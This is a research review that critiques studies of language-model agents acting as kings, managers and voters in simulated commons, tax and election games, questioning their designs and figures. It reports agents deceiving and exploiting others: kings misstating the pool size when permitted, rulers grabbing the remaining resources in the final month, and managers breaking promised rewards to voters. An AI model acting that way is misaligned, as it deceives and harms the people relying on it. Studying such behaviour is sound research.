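Before the last month, the same king should hold back. Suppose the peasants take $12 each every month, leaving $84. If the king takes all of it in month eleven, he earns $28 and the game ends. If he takes $24 instead, he earns $8 from that money and $15 from the $60 that remains, and the pool refills. In month twelve the peasants leave $84 again and he takes it all, for a two-month total of $51. Holding back costs him $5 in month eleven and earns him $28 in month twelve, so he has reason to do it as long as he expects the peasants to leave him something next month.

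A purely selfish king with cautious peasants would therefore take everything above $60 in each of the first eleven months and everything left in the twelfth. In the surviving runs that Borah describes, the GPT-4o and o3 kings came close to this, taking little at first and a large share only at the end. GPT-4o's king took about $15 in month eleven and about $75 in month twelve. Each month, the prompt states the current month "of 12" and the number of months remaining. In month twelve, one GPT-4o king wrote that there was "no need to consider sustainability", and in every last-month explanation Borah observed in these runs, the king gave the lack of future regrowth as the reason for the switch.

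The peasants switched as well, and so, it seems, did agents with no ruler. Llama-3.3-70B's groups of equals earned $920 in every run, which is exactly what four citizens earn by taking $15 each for eleven months and $30 each in the twelfth, emptying the pool. Grok-4.1 and Gemini-3.1-Flash have the same total. (By Borah's formal definition such a run lasts only eleven months, but it is counted as twelve in the results.) These agents therefore grabbed what was left at the end whether or not they had power, and power only determined how much each could take.

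The published prompts give each agent the payoff formula but don't tell it to maximise the result. GPT-4o's king adopted that goal on its own. Borah reports no rerun with the end date hidden, which would show how much the kings' good conduct and their final grab depended on knowing when the simulation would end.

GPT-4o shows a trace of generosity in the middle months. If the peasants leave $84 and the king takes $15 when a selfish king would take $24, he gives up 75 cents and each peasant gains $2.25. This could equally be caution about letting the pool shrink. One GPT-4o king took nothing in the first month, but he described this as a way to encourage restraint in the peasants, which makes it closer to an investment than a gift.

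### When the cap comes off

The contrast between rules and disposition is sharpest for GPT-5, whose pool survived in every run under a boss and in none under a king. The monthly figures count against the conclusion that GPT-5 behaves well only when someone can stop it.

GPT-5's boss took about $30 every month, the most the rules allowed, while the workers took about $9 each. The total of $57 was just inside the sustainable limit, and the pool survived because the workers took so little. Two human annotators read samples of this boss's reasoning and classified 80 per cent of them as prosocial, so the boss used considerate language while taking the maximum.

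GPT-5's king took less than the boss in the first month, an average of $25.80, but over whole runs the two took almost the same share of what the others had left, 37.5 and 37.3 per cent. The subordinates' behaviour changed far more. GPT-5's workers first took more than their sustainable share in month twelve, while its peasants did so, on average, before the end of month two. The peasants explained that the king could take whatever they left, so only the money they took themselves was safe. Peasants running on o3 and o4-mini reasoned the same way. In these groups, much of the damage came from the possibility that the king would exploit the peasants, whatever he intended.

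The cap restrained other leaders directly. Mistral-Large-3 and Gemma-3-27B also went from five surviving runs with bosses to none with kings, but their kings took everything in the first month. As bosses, they had taken more than an equal share in 95 and 67 per cent of months respectively, and the $30 limit let the runs survive.

Borah argues that the most powerful agent largely determines what happens to the pool, citing a correlation of −0.86 between the leader's share and survival time. Some of that correlation is arithmetic, because a king who takes the entire remainder ends the game at once. The leader's share is also averaged over the months played, so it is hard to compare between short and long runs. Llama-3.3-70B's king looks moderate at 40 per cent, but he took $60 of the $75 available (80 per cent) in the first month and nothing in the second, when the pool collapsed.

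The cap itself clearly helps. In the six models of the main comparison, pools lasted 8.23 months on average with a boss and 4.53 with a king. Of thirty matched pairs of runs, the boss's group lasted longer in 22 and the king's in one. But the king's game changes the wording as well as removing the cap. The boss becomes a king, the workers become peasants, and the prompt now mentions the ruler's "sovereign right" to whatever remains.

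### Would "Agent D" behave like a king?

Stories about kings and peasants are common in the text that models learn from, so a model might act like a tyrant because it is called a "king". Borah tested this by rerunning the king game with "Agent D" in place of the king and "Agent A" in place of the peasants.

Changing the labels made little difference for GPT-4o or GPT-4o-mini. GPT-4o's pool still lasted in all five runs, and its leader took 30.0 per cent of the remainder, compared with 29.7 per cent under the royal title. GPT-4o-mini's pool still collapsed after about a month in all five runs, and its leader took 98.3 per cent, compared with 96.1 per cent under the royal title.

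GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini were poor candidates for the test, however, because GPT-4o's pool survives with either ruler and GPT-4o-mini's with neither, so a change of title could make little difference to survival. Borah did not test neutral labels on GPT-5, Mistral-Large-3 or Gemma-3-27B, the models whose groups went from complete survival to complete collapse when the boss became a king. For those three, the results do not separate the effect of the missing cap from the effect of the royal vocabulary. It is also unclear whether the phrase "sovereign right" stayed in the neutral prompt.

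Borah used the same two models to check whether the results depend on temperature. At higher temperatures, GPT-4o's pool survived under a king in four or five of five runs, while GPT-4o-mini's never survived.

Wording probably matters more in the lying-king game. Before each announcement, the prompt tells the king that the figure he gives "does not need to match the true pool value", then asks him to explain his strategy. Kings running on the six main models gave a false figure in 108 of 115 months. As with AgentElect's deceptive prompt, this result shows only what models do when they are allowed to lie.

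The lies also served different purposes. An o3 king announced $80 when the pool held $120, which would tend to make the peasants more careful, and then took nothing. A GPT-4o king announced $100 and took $60 of the $93 that the peasants left. Counting false statements alone would put these two rulers in the same category. The peasants' standing instructions describe the commons as worth $120, and one o3 peasant used this to detect the first lie. Across the six models, survival was only 0.7 months shorter when the king could lie than in the ordinary king game, a difference that could be due to chance, but the king's share of the remainder rose by about nine percentage points.

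### Human kings played only once

SovSim takes its pool, payoffs and powers from a laboratory experiment with 280 people that Cox, Ostrom and Walker reported in 2011. Nineteen groups of four played the king game, and according to Borah the human kings took $18.16 on average. Borah compares this with what the simulated kings took in the first month:

| King | Average taken in month one |
|---|---|
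| o3 | $12.60 |
| GPT-4o | $17.40 |
| Humans | $18.16 |
| GPT-5 | $25.80 |
| o4-mini | $28.80 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | $60.00 |
| GPT-4o-mini | $72.60 |

GPT-4o's king looks very similar to the human kings here, but their incentives differed. The people played a single round, so their pool never regrew and they had no later months to protect. A human king who cared only about money should have taken everything, and holding back cost the human kings money. GPT-4o's king had eleven more months to come, so holding back was in his financial interest.

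SovSim's last month has the same incentive as the human game, and in that month GPT-4o's king took about $75, roughly four times the human average. The comparison isn't perfect, because month twelve follows eleven months of play with the same peasants, but it matches the incentives better than a comparison with month one, and it reverses the conclusion.

The figures for the peasants cannot be used. Borah states that the human peasants left $13.41 in the pool before the king moved, but also that the kings then took more than that, which is impossible. The figures for five of the six models have the same problem. The column must report something other than what its description says, and without the correct figure nobody can calculate what share of the available money the human kings took.

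The human experiment also included a version that SovSim leaves out. Each player began with $30 of private money and decided how much to put into a group fund, from which the king could then take. The possible payoffs were the same as in the common-pool version, yet kings took an average of only 63 cents. Describing the money as other people's contributions cut the amount kings took by a factor of nearly thirty. Borah omitted this version partly because standard economic theory predicts identical behaviour in both, but that would have been a good reason to include it in a study of how wording affects simulated rulers.

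### One sentence about duty

*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* reports a larger test of wording. It introduces GovSim-SelfGovern, a version of the fishing village in which five agents write laws as short computer programs, preview the effects and vote. Laws that pass take effect automatically and can limit catches, move savings between agents or expel an agent.

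Each agent needs seven units of fish a month. If its catch and savings fall short, it starves and leaves the game. A full lake usually supplies 50 units a month, well above the 35 that the five agents need. In the harshest version, the lake shrinks until it can supply only 28, enough for four agents, so one will starve unless the group has savings from elsewhere.

To isolate the effect of wording, the study put the same law, which expels one named agent, to a vote 5,760 times, with eight models and under varying conditions. Sometimes the named agent was the voter. With no extra text, agents accepted their own expulsion in 4 per cent of ballots when fish were plentiful, 8 per cent when supplies were just sufficient and 34 per cent when the lake could not feed everyone.

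Adding a sentence about duty to the community raised that last figure to 91 per cent, and a sentence about acting in one's own interest lowered it to 2.5 per cent. The choice of sentence made a difference of 88.5 percentage points, with the law, the lake and the models unchanged. When fish were plentiful, the difference was less than nine points, so framing mattered most when a sacrifice could achieve something.

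Averaged over all three lakes, the duty sentence raised agents' acceptance of their own expulsion by about 36 points, but of another agent's expulsion by only 6. The self-interest sentence raised support for expelling others by 13 points and lowered acceptance of one's own expulsion by 14. Telling voters that expulsion required a documented violation, public evidence and a prior warning cut support for expelling another agent by 28 points, while telling them that the expelled agent would die cut it by only 10.

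Even the layout of a ballot had a large effect. In a separate set of votes on a law from one of the simulations, voters approved an expulsion on only 8.3 per cent of ballots when the preview named the victim. When the law postponed the expulsion, so that the preview showed nobody leaving, approval rose to 54.7 per cent. Two-thirds of the voters' explanations for these postponed laws mentioned the removal, so voters had generally noticed it.

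All of these ballots went to ordinary members of the group. The study also tried a dictator, a single agent who could enact laws without a vote, on the harshest lake. Under the dictator, the group reached month twelve with nobody starving in 15 per cent of runs, compared with 2.5 per cent under majority rule. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Only two of the eight models succeeded under a dictator, Qwen 3.5 122B in four runs out of five and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in two.

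The software rejects any law that would remove the dictator, so a dictator could not show benevolence by making the sacrifice that 91 per cent of voters accepted. The study also did not give the duty sentence to a dictator, so it is not known whether the sentence would change a dictator as much as it changes a voter.

Proposals to expel members almost vanished when the group started with 100 units in a common treasury. The success rate under ordinary voting rose to 27.5 per cent, and ten of the eleven successful groups kept all five members. A researcher who saw only those runs might attribute the lack of expulsions to the agents' kindness rather than to the treasury.

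### A ruler with nothing to gain

Shi, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard*, removed voting and rivals. One model acts as a "dictator" and hands out tasks to twelve smaller language models. The tasks stand for paid work, so a recipient with more tasks is better off. Shi and colleagues conclude that most models in the dictator role favour productivity over equality and that ordinary persuasion easily shifts their decisions.

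The detailed results come from the preprint by Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025), which tested twenty models. Recipients answer factual and mathematical questions. A correct answer earns one point, and longer answers cost more. Efficiency is points divided by cost. Fairness is GovSim's equality measure applied to the number of tasks each recipient received. The overall score is efficiency multiplied by fairness.

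Every model shared out the work less equally than random assignment, which had a fairness of 0.817. The fairest model reached 0.637. The models' efficiency was also too low to call them utilitarian. No model exceeded 69.46, while a simple rule that favoured the recipients with the best returns so far reached 122.19. GPT-5 was the least fair of the twenty models and the second least efficient. On the combined score, random assignment beat fifteen of the models, and a rule that always gave the next task to whoever had received the fewest beat all twenty.

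Shi and colleagues trace part of the problem to reputation. The allocator starts with each recipient's public rating, and models that did well on general chat rankings tended to trust those ratings over actual results. This resembles favouritism, since the favoured recipients had not earned the work by their conduct in the game. But the design encourages it, because the allocator sees only the three most recent turns and so has little other evidence.

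The researchers then added persuasive text to the instructions of ten models. A promised reward for equality and a threatened penalty for inequality each raised fairness by an average of 0.08, at a cost of about seven and six points of efficiency. Appeals to social norms and to fairness as a value in itself raised it by 0.03 and 0.02. Claude Sonnet 4 responded most strongly, gaining 0.23 in fairness under threat and losing almost 18 points of efficiency. (DeepSeek-V3.1 has identical figures for the threat and the appeal to norms, which looks like a copying error.)

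An instruction with no moral content could affect fairness more than the threat did. When DeepSeek-V3 had to explain each choice in a single sentence, its fairness fell from 0.59 to 0.45, while the threat had raised it by only 0.08. A researcher who limits the length of answers to save money could unintentionally change a simulated ruler's apparent values.

The allocator keeps nothing for itself, so its unequal decisions are not exploitation, and it gives up nothing by being fair. The recipients can't respond to unfair treatment because the researchers computed all their answers in advance. The benchmark measures how a model distributes other people's opportunities and how easily text changes that distribution. Games like SovSim are needed to test whether the same model would put its own interests first.

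### Greed and kindness under identical rules

Under the same rules and prompts in SovSim, Gemini-3.1-Flash's king took 15.2 per cent of the remainder and GPT-4o-mini's took 96.1 per cent. Some difference between the models must explain the gap, but it need not be a difference in greed or kindness.

In one run, GPT-4o-mini, playing the king, took $72 of the $78 available and wrote that this left "a reasonable amount in the pool for regeneration". The published prompts never mention that the game ends if the pool falls below $12, so the model had no information that taking $72 would end it. The choice was bad even under the rules in the prompts, since the remaining $6 would have grown only to $12. The same model could calculate a sustainable amount, answering all fifty questions correctly when asked separately, but as king it mostly compared payoffs within a single month.

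Taking everything at once earned the king far less than restraint could have. The payoffs for Gemma-3-27B imply that each peasant took $9 in the first month and that the king took the remaining $93, which earned him $31. If the peasants had kept taking $9, a patient king could have earned $26 a month for eleven months and $31 in the last, or $317 in total. Gemma's king exploited the peasants in that he used his power to take far more than a sustainable share. But he also lost about nine-tenths of what he could have earned, which suggests short-sightedness at least as much as selfishness.

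Gemini-3.1-Flash is the best candidate for a benevolent ruler, although a selfish king would also have held back. Its king took more than an equal share in only one of the twelve months, while its peasants did so in all of them. If three peasants take $18 each, they leave $66, and a king who wants a full pool next month can take only $6. When the rules let the same model misstate the size of the pool, its king took 52.4 per cent of the remainder and every run ended after three months.

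The clearest evidence about motives comes from the last month, when taking less earns the king less and brings no future reward. By taking $75, GPT-4o's king gained $6.25 and cost each of the three peasants $18.75. No persona told him to do this and he understood the arithmetic, so it is a better example of exploitation than any of the early collapses. But agents without a ruler did the same in their own last month. To show that holding office makes a model more exploitative, a study would have to give an ordinary member the same chance to move last and take without limit, with no title and no mention of power, and find that it took less than the king.

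## Managers who keep winning elections, and the favours they trade

In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (Seyedin, Yun and colleagues, 2026), agents could vote out their leader, whereas nobody in SovSim could remove a king. Five agents in its Hierarchical Game elect a manager every five rounds. Groups whose agents all ran on the same model never replaced their manager in 27 elections, and groups of different models did so in only 4 of 48. Candidates also offered private deals for votes, and more of them did so when the post carried a salary.

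Entrenchment could explain the managers' repeated election wins, and favouritism could explain their deals, but there are other possible explanations for both, several of which come from the game's rules.

### The game and its twelve experiments

Each agent receives 20 tokens a round and decides how many to put into a common pool. The software multiplies the pool by 1.6 and divides it equally, so an agent that contributes $c_i$ earns

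$$\pi_i=(20-c_i)+\frac{1.6\sum_j c_j}{5}.$$

A contributed token returns 0.32 tokens to the agent that gave it, so each agent earns most by contributing nothing, whatever the others do. But if all five contribute everything, they earn 32 tokens each, compared with 20 if nobody contributes.

The manager sees what each agent contributed, while the workers see only the total. The manager can then spend up to ten tokens of its own earnings on punishments and another ten on rewards. Each token spent takes three tokens from the target or gives it three. A worker gains 13.6 tokens by keeping all 20, and five tokens of punishment take away 15, so a manager can make free-riding unprofitable for two workers at once. A selfish manager has less reason to give rewards, because it earns back a token spent on them only if later contributions rise by more than three tokens. The published rules do not specify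 whether a manager may reward itself. If it may, it can gain up to 20 tokens a round from the position, even without a salary.

Before each vote the incumbent defends its record. All the candidates then make speeches and may send private messages to individual voters. Each agent has one vote, the candidate with the most votes wins, and the software breaks ties at random. The incumbent may stand again and vote for itself. The agents have no personas, but the prompt gives them the goal of maximising their own total earnings.

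Seyedin and colleagues ran the game on GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3, Grok 3 and Qwen Plus. According to the main text, each condition had five runs of 20 rounds, but the appendix gives two to five runs. "Cooperation" in the table below is the share of decisions in which an agent contributed anything, so contributing one token counts as much as contributing 20.

| Experiment | Groups | Manager | Conditions | Main result |
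|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | One model | None | 6 | Cooperation from 0% (Qwen) to 100% (Claude) |
| Communication | One model | None | 24 | Average of 59% in silence, 92% with public messages |
| Mixed, unmanaged | Mostly five models | None | 7 | 80.5% to 99.5% |
| Mixed | Five models | Elected | 6 | 99% to 100% |
| Majority and minority | Three agents of one model, two of another | Elected | 15 | The majority's habits mostly prevailed |
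| Manager type | One model | Fixed, elected or rotating | 18 | Grok rose to 100%, Qwen to 56–76% |
| Manager's pay | One model | Elected | 12 | More private deals with a salary |
| Visibility of punishment | One model | Elected | 8 | Slightly more broken promises when punishment was anonymous |
| Foreign manager | One manager, four workers of another model | Fixed | 6 | Qwen workers at 91–95% |
| Beliefs about the others | One model | Elected | 24 | Little change |
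| Beliefs, Qwen and Grok only | One model | Elected | 4 | Little change |
| Names revealed | Five models | Elected | 6 | No change reported |

Small differences in these figures mean little, since Gemini cooperated 96 per cent of the time in one experiment without communication and 55.5 per cent in another.

### Which elections the count covers

Seyedin and colleagues say the election results cover all their experiments, but in the appendix they attribute them only to the comparison of manager types and the mixed groups. Same-model groups held elections in 54 conditions, made up of the six with an elected manager in the manager-type experiment and 48 in later experiments. Mixed groups held elections in 27 conditions. Each condition had five runs with three elections per run, so there should be 810 elections in same-model groups and 405 in mixed ones.

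Even the two experiments named in the appendix should have produced more elections than the paper reports. Six models with an elected manager, at three elections per run, would produce 36 elections with two runs each and 90 with five. The paper reports 27, which isn't divisible by six, so the models cannot have contributed equally. The 48 elections in mixed groups would fit six mixes with two runs each and four elections per run, which suggests that these groups had two runs rather than five.

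The models behave so differently that it matters which elections are missing. A Claude group in which everyone contributes has little reason to change its manager, while a Qwen group has a much better reason, because contributions are low and agents often break their promises. If Qwen's voters kept re-electing managers who failed to fix this, that would be good evidence of entrenchment, but Seyedin and colleagues do not break the count down by model. Elections in the same run also share a history, so 27 elections amount to fewer than 27 independent observations.

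### Why an incumbent might keep winning

If all five candidates were equally likely to win, an incumbent would win re-election one time in five. Incumbents won far more often than equal odds would explain, but the voting rule gives them a large advantage even before anyone has a reason to prefer them.

If the incumbent votes for itself and the other four agents choose among the five candidates at random, the incumbent wins 46 per cent of the time, because the votes against it rarely go to the same challenger. With one dependable supporter it wins 82 per cent of the time, and with two it cannot lose. The mixed groups kept their manager in 92 per cent of elections, which would take only slightly more than one dependable supporter. This agrees with the explanation Seyedin and colleagues prefer, that challengers split the opposition. They report that votes were widely spread but do not give the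 tallies.

A split opposition does not explain why one or two voters would choose the incumbent every time. They may have been satisfied. Mixed groups with an elected manager cooperated in at least 99 per cent of decisions, and an agent trying to maximise its earnings has no reason to disturb that. In a same-model group, all the candidates are copies of one model with nearly the same prompt, so a new manager would probably govern just like the old one. Seyedin and colleagues conclude that elections "do not correct" bad leadership, but most of these groups may have had little bad leadership to correct.

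Voters also know more about the incumbent than about anyone else. They see its rewards and punishments, and its justification for the punishments, but they never see what individual challengers contributed. A cautious voter might sensibly prefer a manager with a decent record to a challenger who has only given a speech.

The order of the speeches is another possible cause, because the incumbent speaks first and language models sometimes favour whatever comes first. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini compared pairs of answers and chose the first one on 21 of 29 questions. GPT-4.1-mini did so on 17, which could easily be chance. *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026) reports that models' choices shifted towards the top of the list as the number of options grew. A control with reversed numbering suggested that the order caused this shift, not the low numbers. The Hierarchical Game has only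 five candidates, so this bias may be small there, and it probably varies between the six models.

A fixed preference for one label would look even more like entrenchment. If a model tends to answer "Agent 0" when it is unsure, Agent 0 could win every election, leaving turnover at zero. An older experiment makes this a realistic concern. In *LLM Voting* (2024), models voted on 24 projects. Reversing the projects' identification numbers without changing their order noticeably shifted GPT-4's group result and moved up some of the least popular projects. Seyedin and colleagues do not mention randomising the candidates' order or labels. Their sample prompt lists the agents from 0 to 4, with GPT-4o as Agent 0 and Grok as Agent 4.

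Finally, every prompt contains the full history of the game. If this includes past election results, a voter in the third election reads that the same agent won the first two, and the model may vote for that agent again to continue the pattern. The incumbent can also use its budget to reward its supporters before the vote, which no challenger can do.

These causes predict different results if the rules change:

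| Possible cause | Change to the game | Expected result if the cause matters |
|---|---|---|
| Speaking order or label | Shuffle both, separately for each voter | Incumbents lose more often |
| The incumbent's own vote | Forbid all agents to vote for themselves | Incumbents lose more often |
| Split opposition | Hold a run-off between the top two candidates | Challengers win some run-offs |
| Past results in the prompt | Delete earlier votes and winners | Incumbents lose more often |
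| Unequal information | Show every candidate's contributions | Generous challengers gain votes |
| Satisfaction with results | Install a manager that punishes contributors | Voters remove it |

Seyedin and colleagues report none of these ablations. They could approximate two of them without running a new game, by recounting the existing ballots without the incumbents' own votes and by checking how often the opposition was large enough to win a run-off. The pay experiment could also help. In one condition the manager loses three tokens a round, so an agent trying to maximise its earnings should want to lose office. If incumbents kept winning there too, ambition would be an unlikely explanation, but they do not report turnover separately for that condition.

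*LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) shows how to separate the effect of position from that of past success. In two conditions of its experiment, agents recommending songs each saw the titles in their own random order, so a preference for the top of the list could not favour any particular song. In a third condition, popular songs moved to the top, which mixed the two effects. Most of the language models showed little position bias when they chose independently, which suggests that position may not explain much in the Hierarchical Game either. But in that game the previous winner always speaks first, so the two advantages occur together.

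### Leaders who change almost every year

Elections in a simulated economy produced much more turnover. In *LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025), each worker has a skill level and chooses how many hours to work. A planner sets the income tax rates, and the software divides the revenue equally among the workers. In the version with elections, candidates publish their reasoning and a proposed tax schedule, and the workers vote at the end of each tax year.

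Karten and colleagues describe a run with three workers in which two repeatedly put each other in charge as planner. Those two kept their own utility (a score for income minus the burden of work) at around 8,000, while the third worker's stayed about 25 per cent lower. In their run with 100 workers, the planner changed almost every year, and social welfare jumped when a good planner took over and drifted when a bad one did.

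The three-worker run is closer to exploitation by a majority than to one leader holding on to office, because the post passes between two workers. This doesn't require a private deal, since any two workers who want similar taxes have a reason to vote for each other every year, and together they always win. The workers in this run had personas with opinions about tax. One of the published personas is an entrepreneur who feels that higher taxes are "a punishment for success".

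Leaders became entrenched in the small group but not in the large one, though this may not be due to group size. The small group used a utility function that penalises workers who dislike the tax schedule, while the large group used a simpler function and three tax brackets. There is also only one run of each kind.

The voting procedure is unclear too. Karten and colleagues say in their method that workers choose between the incumbent and a single challenger generated by the language model, but in their results they describe workers electing one another. In a contest between two equally attractive candidates, the incumbent should win half the time. If all 100 workers can stand and each is equally likely to win, the incumbent should win one year in a hundred, so chance alone would produce constant turnover. Without knowing which procedure was used, readers can't tell whether the voters were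 holding planners to account or choosing almost at random.

Conflicting interests among voters may help explain the turnover in the tax game. A tax schedule makes some voters richer and others poorer, so the losers have a reason to want a new planner. In the Hierarchical Game, everyone does well when everyone contributes, so candidates have little to disagree about. Running the tax game under the Hierarchical Game's voting rules, or the reverse, would show whether the conflict of interest or the rules account for the turnover.

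### Does a manager favour its own model?

Seyedin and colleagues ask in their introduction whether a manager would quietly favour agents from its own model family. They refer the reader to a section on enforcement, but the groups in that section each run on a single model, so every worker belongs to the manager's family.

The experiment with foreign managers has the opposite problem, because no manager has a worker of its own family to favour. One model permanently manages four workers running on another, such as Claude over Qwen. Seyedin and colleagues conclude that cooperation depended on the workers' model, not the manager's. Qwen workers did cooperate 91 to 95 per cent of the time under Claude, Grok and GPT-4o. But all-Qwen groups cooperated 56 to 76 per cent of the time in one experiment and at least 88.5 per cent in another, so the baseline is too unstable to show whether a foreign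 manager helped. The manager did seem to affect how much the workers gave. Claude workers contributed 10 tokens a round under Qwen and nearly 20 under Grok.

The results may be wrong in listing no spending on punishments or rewards in any of the six foreign-manager pairings. If those zeros are correct, there was no favouritism to measure. But if five agents contribute everything for 20 rounds and nobody receives a reward, the group earns 1,200 tokens more than it would by keeping its endowments, and the published welfare figure for Grok workers under a Claude manager is 1,520. Either the manager did pay rewards, or the welfare figure measures something other than these payoffs.

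In another experiment, Seyedin and colleagues told the mixed groups the name of each agent's model. They report in a single sentence that this changed nothing, but don't say who received the rewards. Each of these groups contains five agents from five different families, so here too no worker comes from the manager's family. Only the experiment with a majority and a minority gave managers workers from both their own family and another, and its prompts hid the model names. The experiments therefore never tested whether a manager favours workers that it knows share its model.

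A manager that sees only agent numbers can still treat its own model family better, but it may be rewarding behaviour that the family shares. Suppose a Claude manager oversees two Claude workers who contribute 16 tokens each and two Qwen workers who contribute five each. If it rewards everyone who gives more than ten, all the rewards go to Claude. A table of rewards by family would show a strong bias, even though the manager applied the same rule to everyone. A manager might also favour agents because they behave as it does. In one private message, a Claude agent tells another agent that both of them keep contributing 16 tokens and adds, "Great minds think alike!" It had noticed the similar conduct without knowing which model the other agent was running on.

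### What happens when agents can see the labels

Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues came closer to a proper test in *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026). They put 9 to 25 agents from up to five model families into two games. In one, the agents had to agree on a leader, who needed at least 75 per cent of the votes. In the other, they voted repeatedly to exclude a member, which took about two-thirds of the votes. No agent gained anything by supporting its own family.

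In each round, an agent voted and sent its choice, with a short message, to two others. The researchers recorded how often the recipients adopted that choice in the next round, then used an algorithm to find clusters of agents that tended to agree. The scores below are for nine agents, three from each of three families. A score near 0 means the clusters were unrelated to the families or labels, and a score of 1 means they matched exactly.

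| What the agents saw | Clusters compared with | Choosing a leader | Excluding a member |
|---|---|---|---|
| No labels | Real families | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| True family names | Real families | 0.53 | 0.76 |
| Shuffled family names | Names shown | 0.35 | 0.69 |
| Shuffled family names | Real families | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| Shuffled colours | Colours shown | 0.28 | 0.95 |
| Shuffled colours | Real families | −0.03 | −0.05 |

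Agents formed almost no factions without labels, and when the labels were false, they grouped by label rather than by actual model. Colour labels, which carry no reputation, had as strong an effect as family names in the exclusion game and nearly as strong an effect in the leadership game. Del Giudice and colleagues ran each configuration 50 times and found the same pattern in larger groups, so this result is much better supported than any finding about favouritism in the Hierarchical Game.

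The labels also made groups worse at reaching decisions, and their success rate fell from 96 to 81 per cent. In a further test, the elected leader's answer to a difficult science question counted as the group's answer, and groups with visible labels were right about 10 per cent less often. These results need not conflict with the finding that revealing names changed nothing in the Hierarchical Game. A group with one agent per family cannot split into families, and Seyedin and colleagues mainly measured contributions, not who agreed with whom.

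No agent in these games holds an office with a budget. Agents do have real power to exclude a member, but they exercise it as a group. The scores also measure whose votes agents adopt, which is not quite the same as whether they favour their own side when handing out benefits.

In several smaller experiments, too, models' favouritism depended on the identity given in the prompt. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025), researchers added a line to the system prompt that named the model either correctly or falsely. The models then associated good qualities with the company that owned the identity they were given. According to *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026), models conformed more to a majority from their own group, but this favouritism was no longer statistically significant when they reasoned step by step. A manager that explains each decision at length might therefore show less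 bias than one that answers at once.

Telling a model that another player is a copy of itself does not always make it more generous. *The AI in the Mirror* (2025) used a repeated public goods game, like the Hierarchical Game but without a manager. The prompt named the other player's model in the "name" condition but not in the "no name" condition. When told that they were playing against themselves, most models contributed less if the prompt was about the collective good and more if it was about self-interest.

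### Conduct usually matters more than the label

The best evidence that agents reward conduct comes from *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (Chen, 2026). Eight agents running on the same model belong to two teams with arbitrary names and divide points among themselves for ten rounds. Each agent then makes separate decisions about how to split ten points between a member of its own team and a member of the other. Chen tested fifteen OpenAI models and three Claude models.

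When an agent gave up nothing by giving points to others, a team name alone produced strong favouritism in most models. GPT-4.1-mini gave its own side 6.2 points more than the other. When the agent could keep points for itself, this gap shrank to 1.8, and every model with a sizeable gap showed a similar drop. A manager in the Hierarchical Game gives rewards out of its own resources, so its position resembles the second version, in which team names alone produce little favouritism.

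In the costly version, the agents' shared history mattered more. To find out why, Chen replaced the real history with scripts. Agents showed almost no favouritism after seeing both teams share equally. When they had seen their own team favour the other side, they did the same, and this held for all fifteen OpenAI models. In another script, each team favoured itself, but one teammate was stingy towards the agent and one outsider was generous. Eleven of the fifteen models gave more to the generous outsider, while the four smallest gave more to the stingy teammate.

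Results from a single starting condition can mislead. When the agents created their own history, GPT-6 Astra, one of the newest models in the test, split points evenly in 590 of 592 decisions and so appeared unbiased. After reading a scripted history in which each team favoured itself, it gave its own side 5.6 points more. Claude Opus 5.5 gave its own side only 0.8 points more after the same kind of history, although it readily copied generosity towards outsiders.

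Chen's teams were not grouped by model family, and no agent held office, so these results can't settle how a manager would treat workers running on its own model, but they do show what a proper test needs. A manager would oversee two workers running on its own model and two running on another, with the software fixing all four contributions at the same level. The researcher would run the game with the workers' model names hidden, shown correctly and swapped. If rewards followed the swapped names, the manager would be responding to the label. If rewards followed the real models even with the names hidden, the manager would have to be recognising something in how the workers write. Equal rewards in all three conditions would suggest that apparent favouritism towards the same model in other studies was a response to the workers' conduct.

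### Private deals and the manager's salary

The Hierarchical Game offers better evidence about private deals, the other kind of favouritism. Seyedin and colleagues compared managers who received no extra pay with those who received five extra tokens a round, and counted private messages that offered a deal. The rates are per 100 agent-rounds, which is one game of five agents and 20 rounds.

| Model | Deals offered per game, no salary | Deals offered per game, salary |
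|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20.0 | 23.8 |
| Qwen Plus | 12.0 | 26.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0 | 7.2 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0 | 4.2 |
| Grok 3 | 0 | 1.4 |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 0 |

Three models started making deals when the post carried a salary. Claude and Qwen already made deals without one, so the abstract is wrong that every model except GPT-4o started. With the salary, Qwen's rate more than doubled and Claude's rose by about a fifth. For Grok, the change was only one or two messages a game.

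The direction of the effect makes sense, because a salary of five tokens adds 25 over a five-round term and the agents are instructed to maximise their earnings. Seyedin and colleagues report that deal-making fell when the post instead cost three tokens a round. Agents also read in the election prompt that candidates "may send private deal messages", so the models did not come up with the idea of making deals themselves. But that sentence appears whether or not the post has a salary, so it cannot explain the difference. The pay experiment is therefore reasonable evidence that a reward for holding office makes some models campaign harder in private.

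Whether the result was favouritism depends on what the deals contained. A computer program and GPT-4o-mini sorted the messages, and nobody has yet checked their categories against human judgement. Seyedin and colleagues define a deal offer as an exchange of votes for promised rewards, but only one of their four published examples mentions a vote. In that message, a Claude agent promises to "reward those who cooperate" and asks for support. This is a promise to reward good conduct, which any honest candidate might make. The other three examples propose that both agents contribute more. (The published messages are shortened, so some may have mentioned votes in the original.)

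Most deals were also broken. Of those that the researchers could trace from the vote to the reward, both sides kept 18 per cent, the voter broke 39 per cent and the manager broke 33 per cent, with the remaining 10 per cent unexplained. Managers who received a vote and gave nothing in return deceived their supporters, but this was not favouritism.

To show favouritism, Seyedin and colleagues would have to compare the rewards of agents who made a deal with those of agents who contributed just as much but made none. They would also have to check whether candidates who offered deals won more often, since an incumbent could stay in office either by buying votes or because the challengers split the opposition. The game's logs should contain the data for both comparisons, but Seyedin and colleagues report neither.

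## One-off simulated towns and the stories told from them

Seyedin and colleagues ran each condition of the Hierarchical Game at least twice. Emergence World, which got far more press coverage, has one published run per model. In it, the New York company Emergence AI put ten agents into each of five virtual towns for 15 days. News sites then reported that Claude had built a peaceful democracy and that Grok's society had died out within four days.

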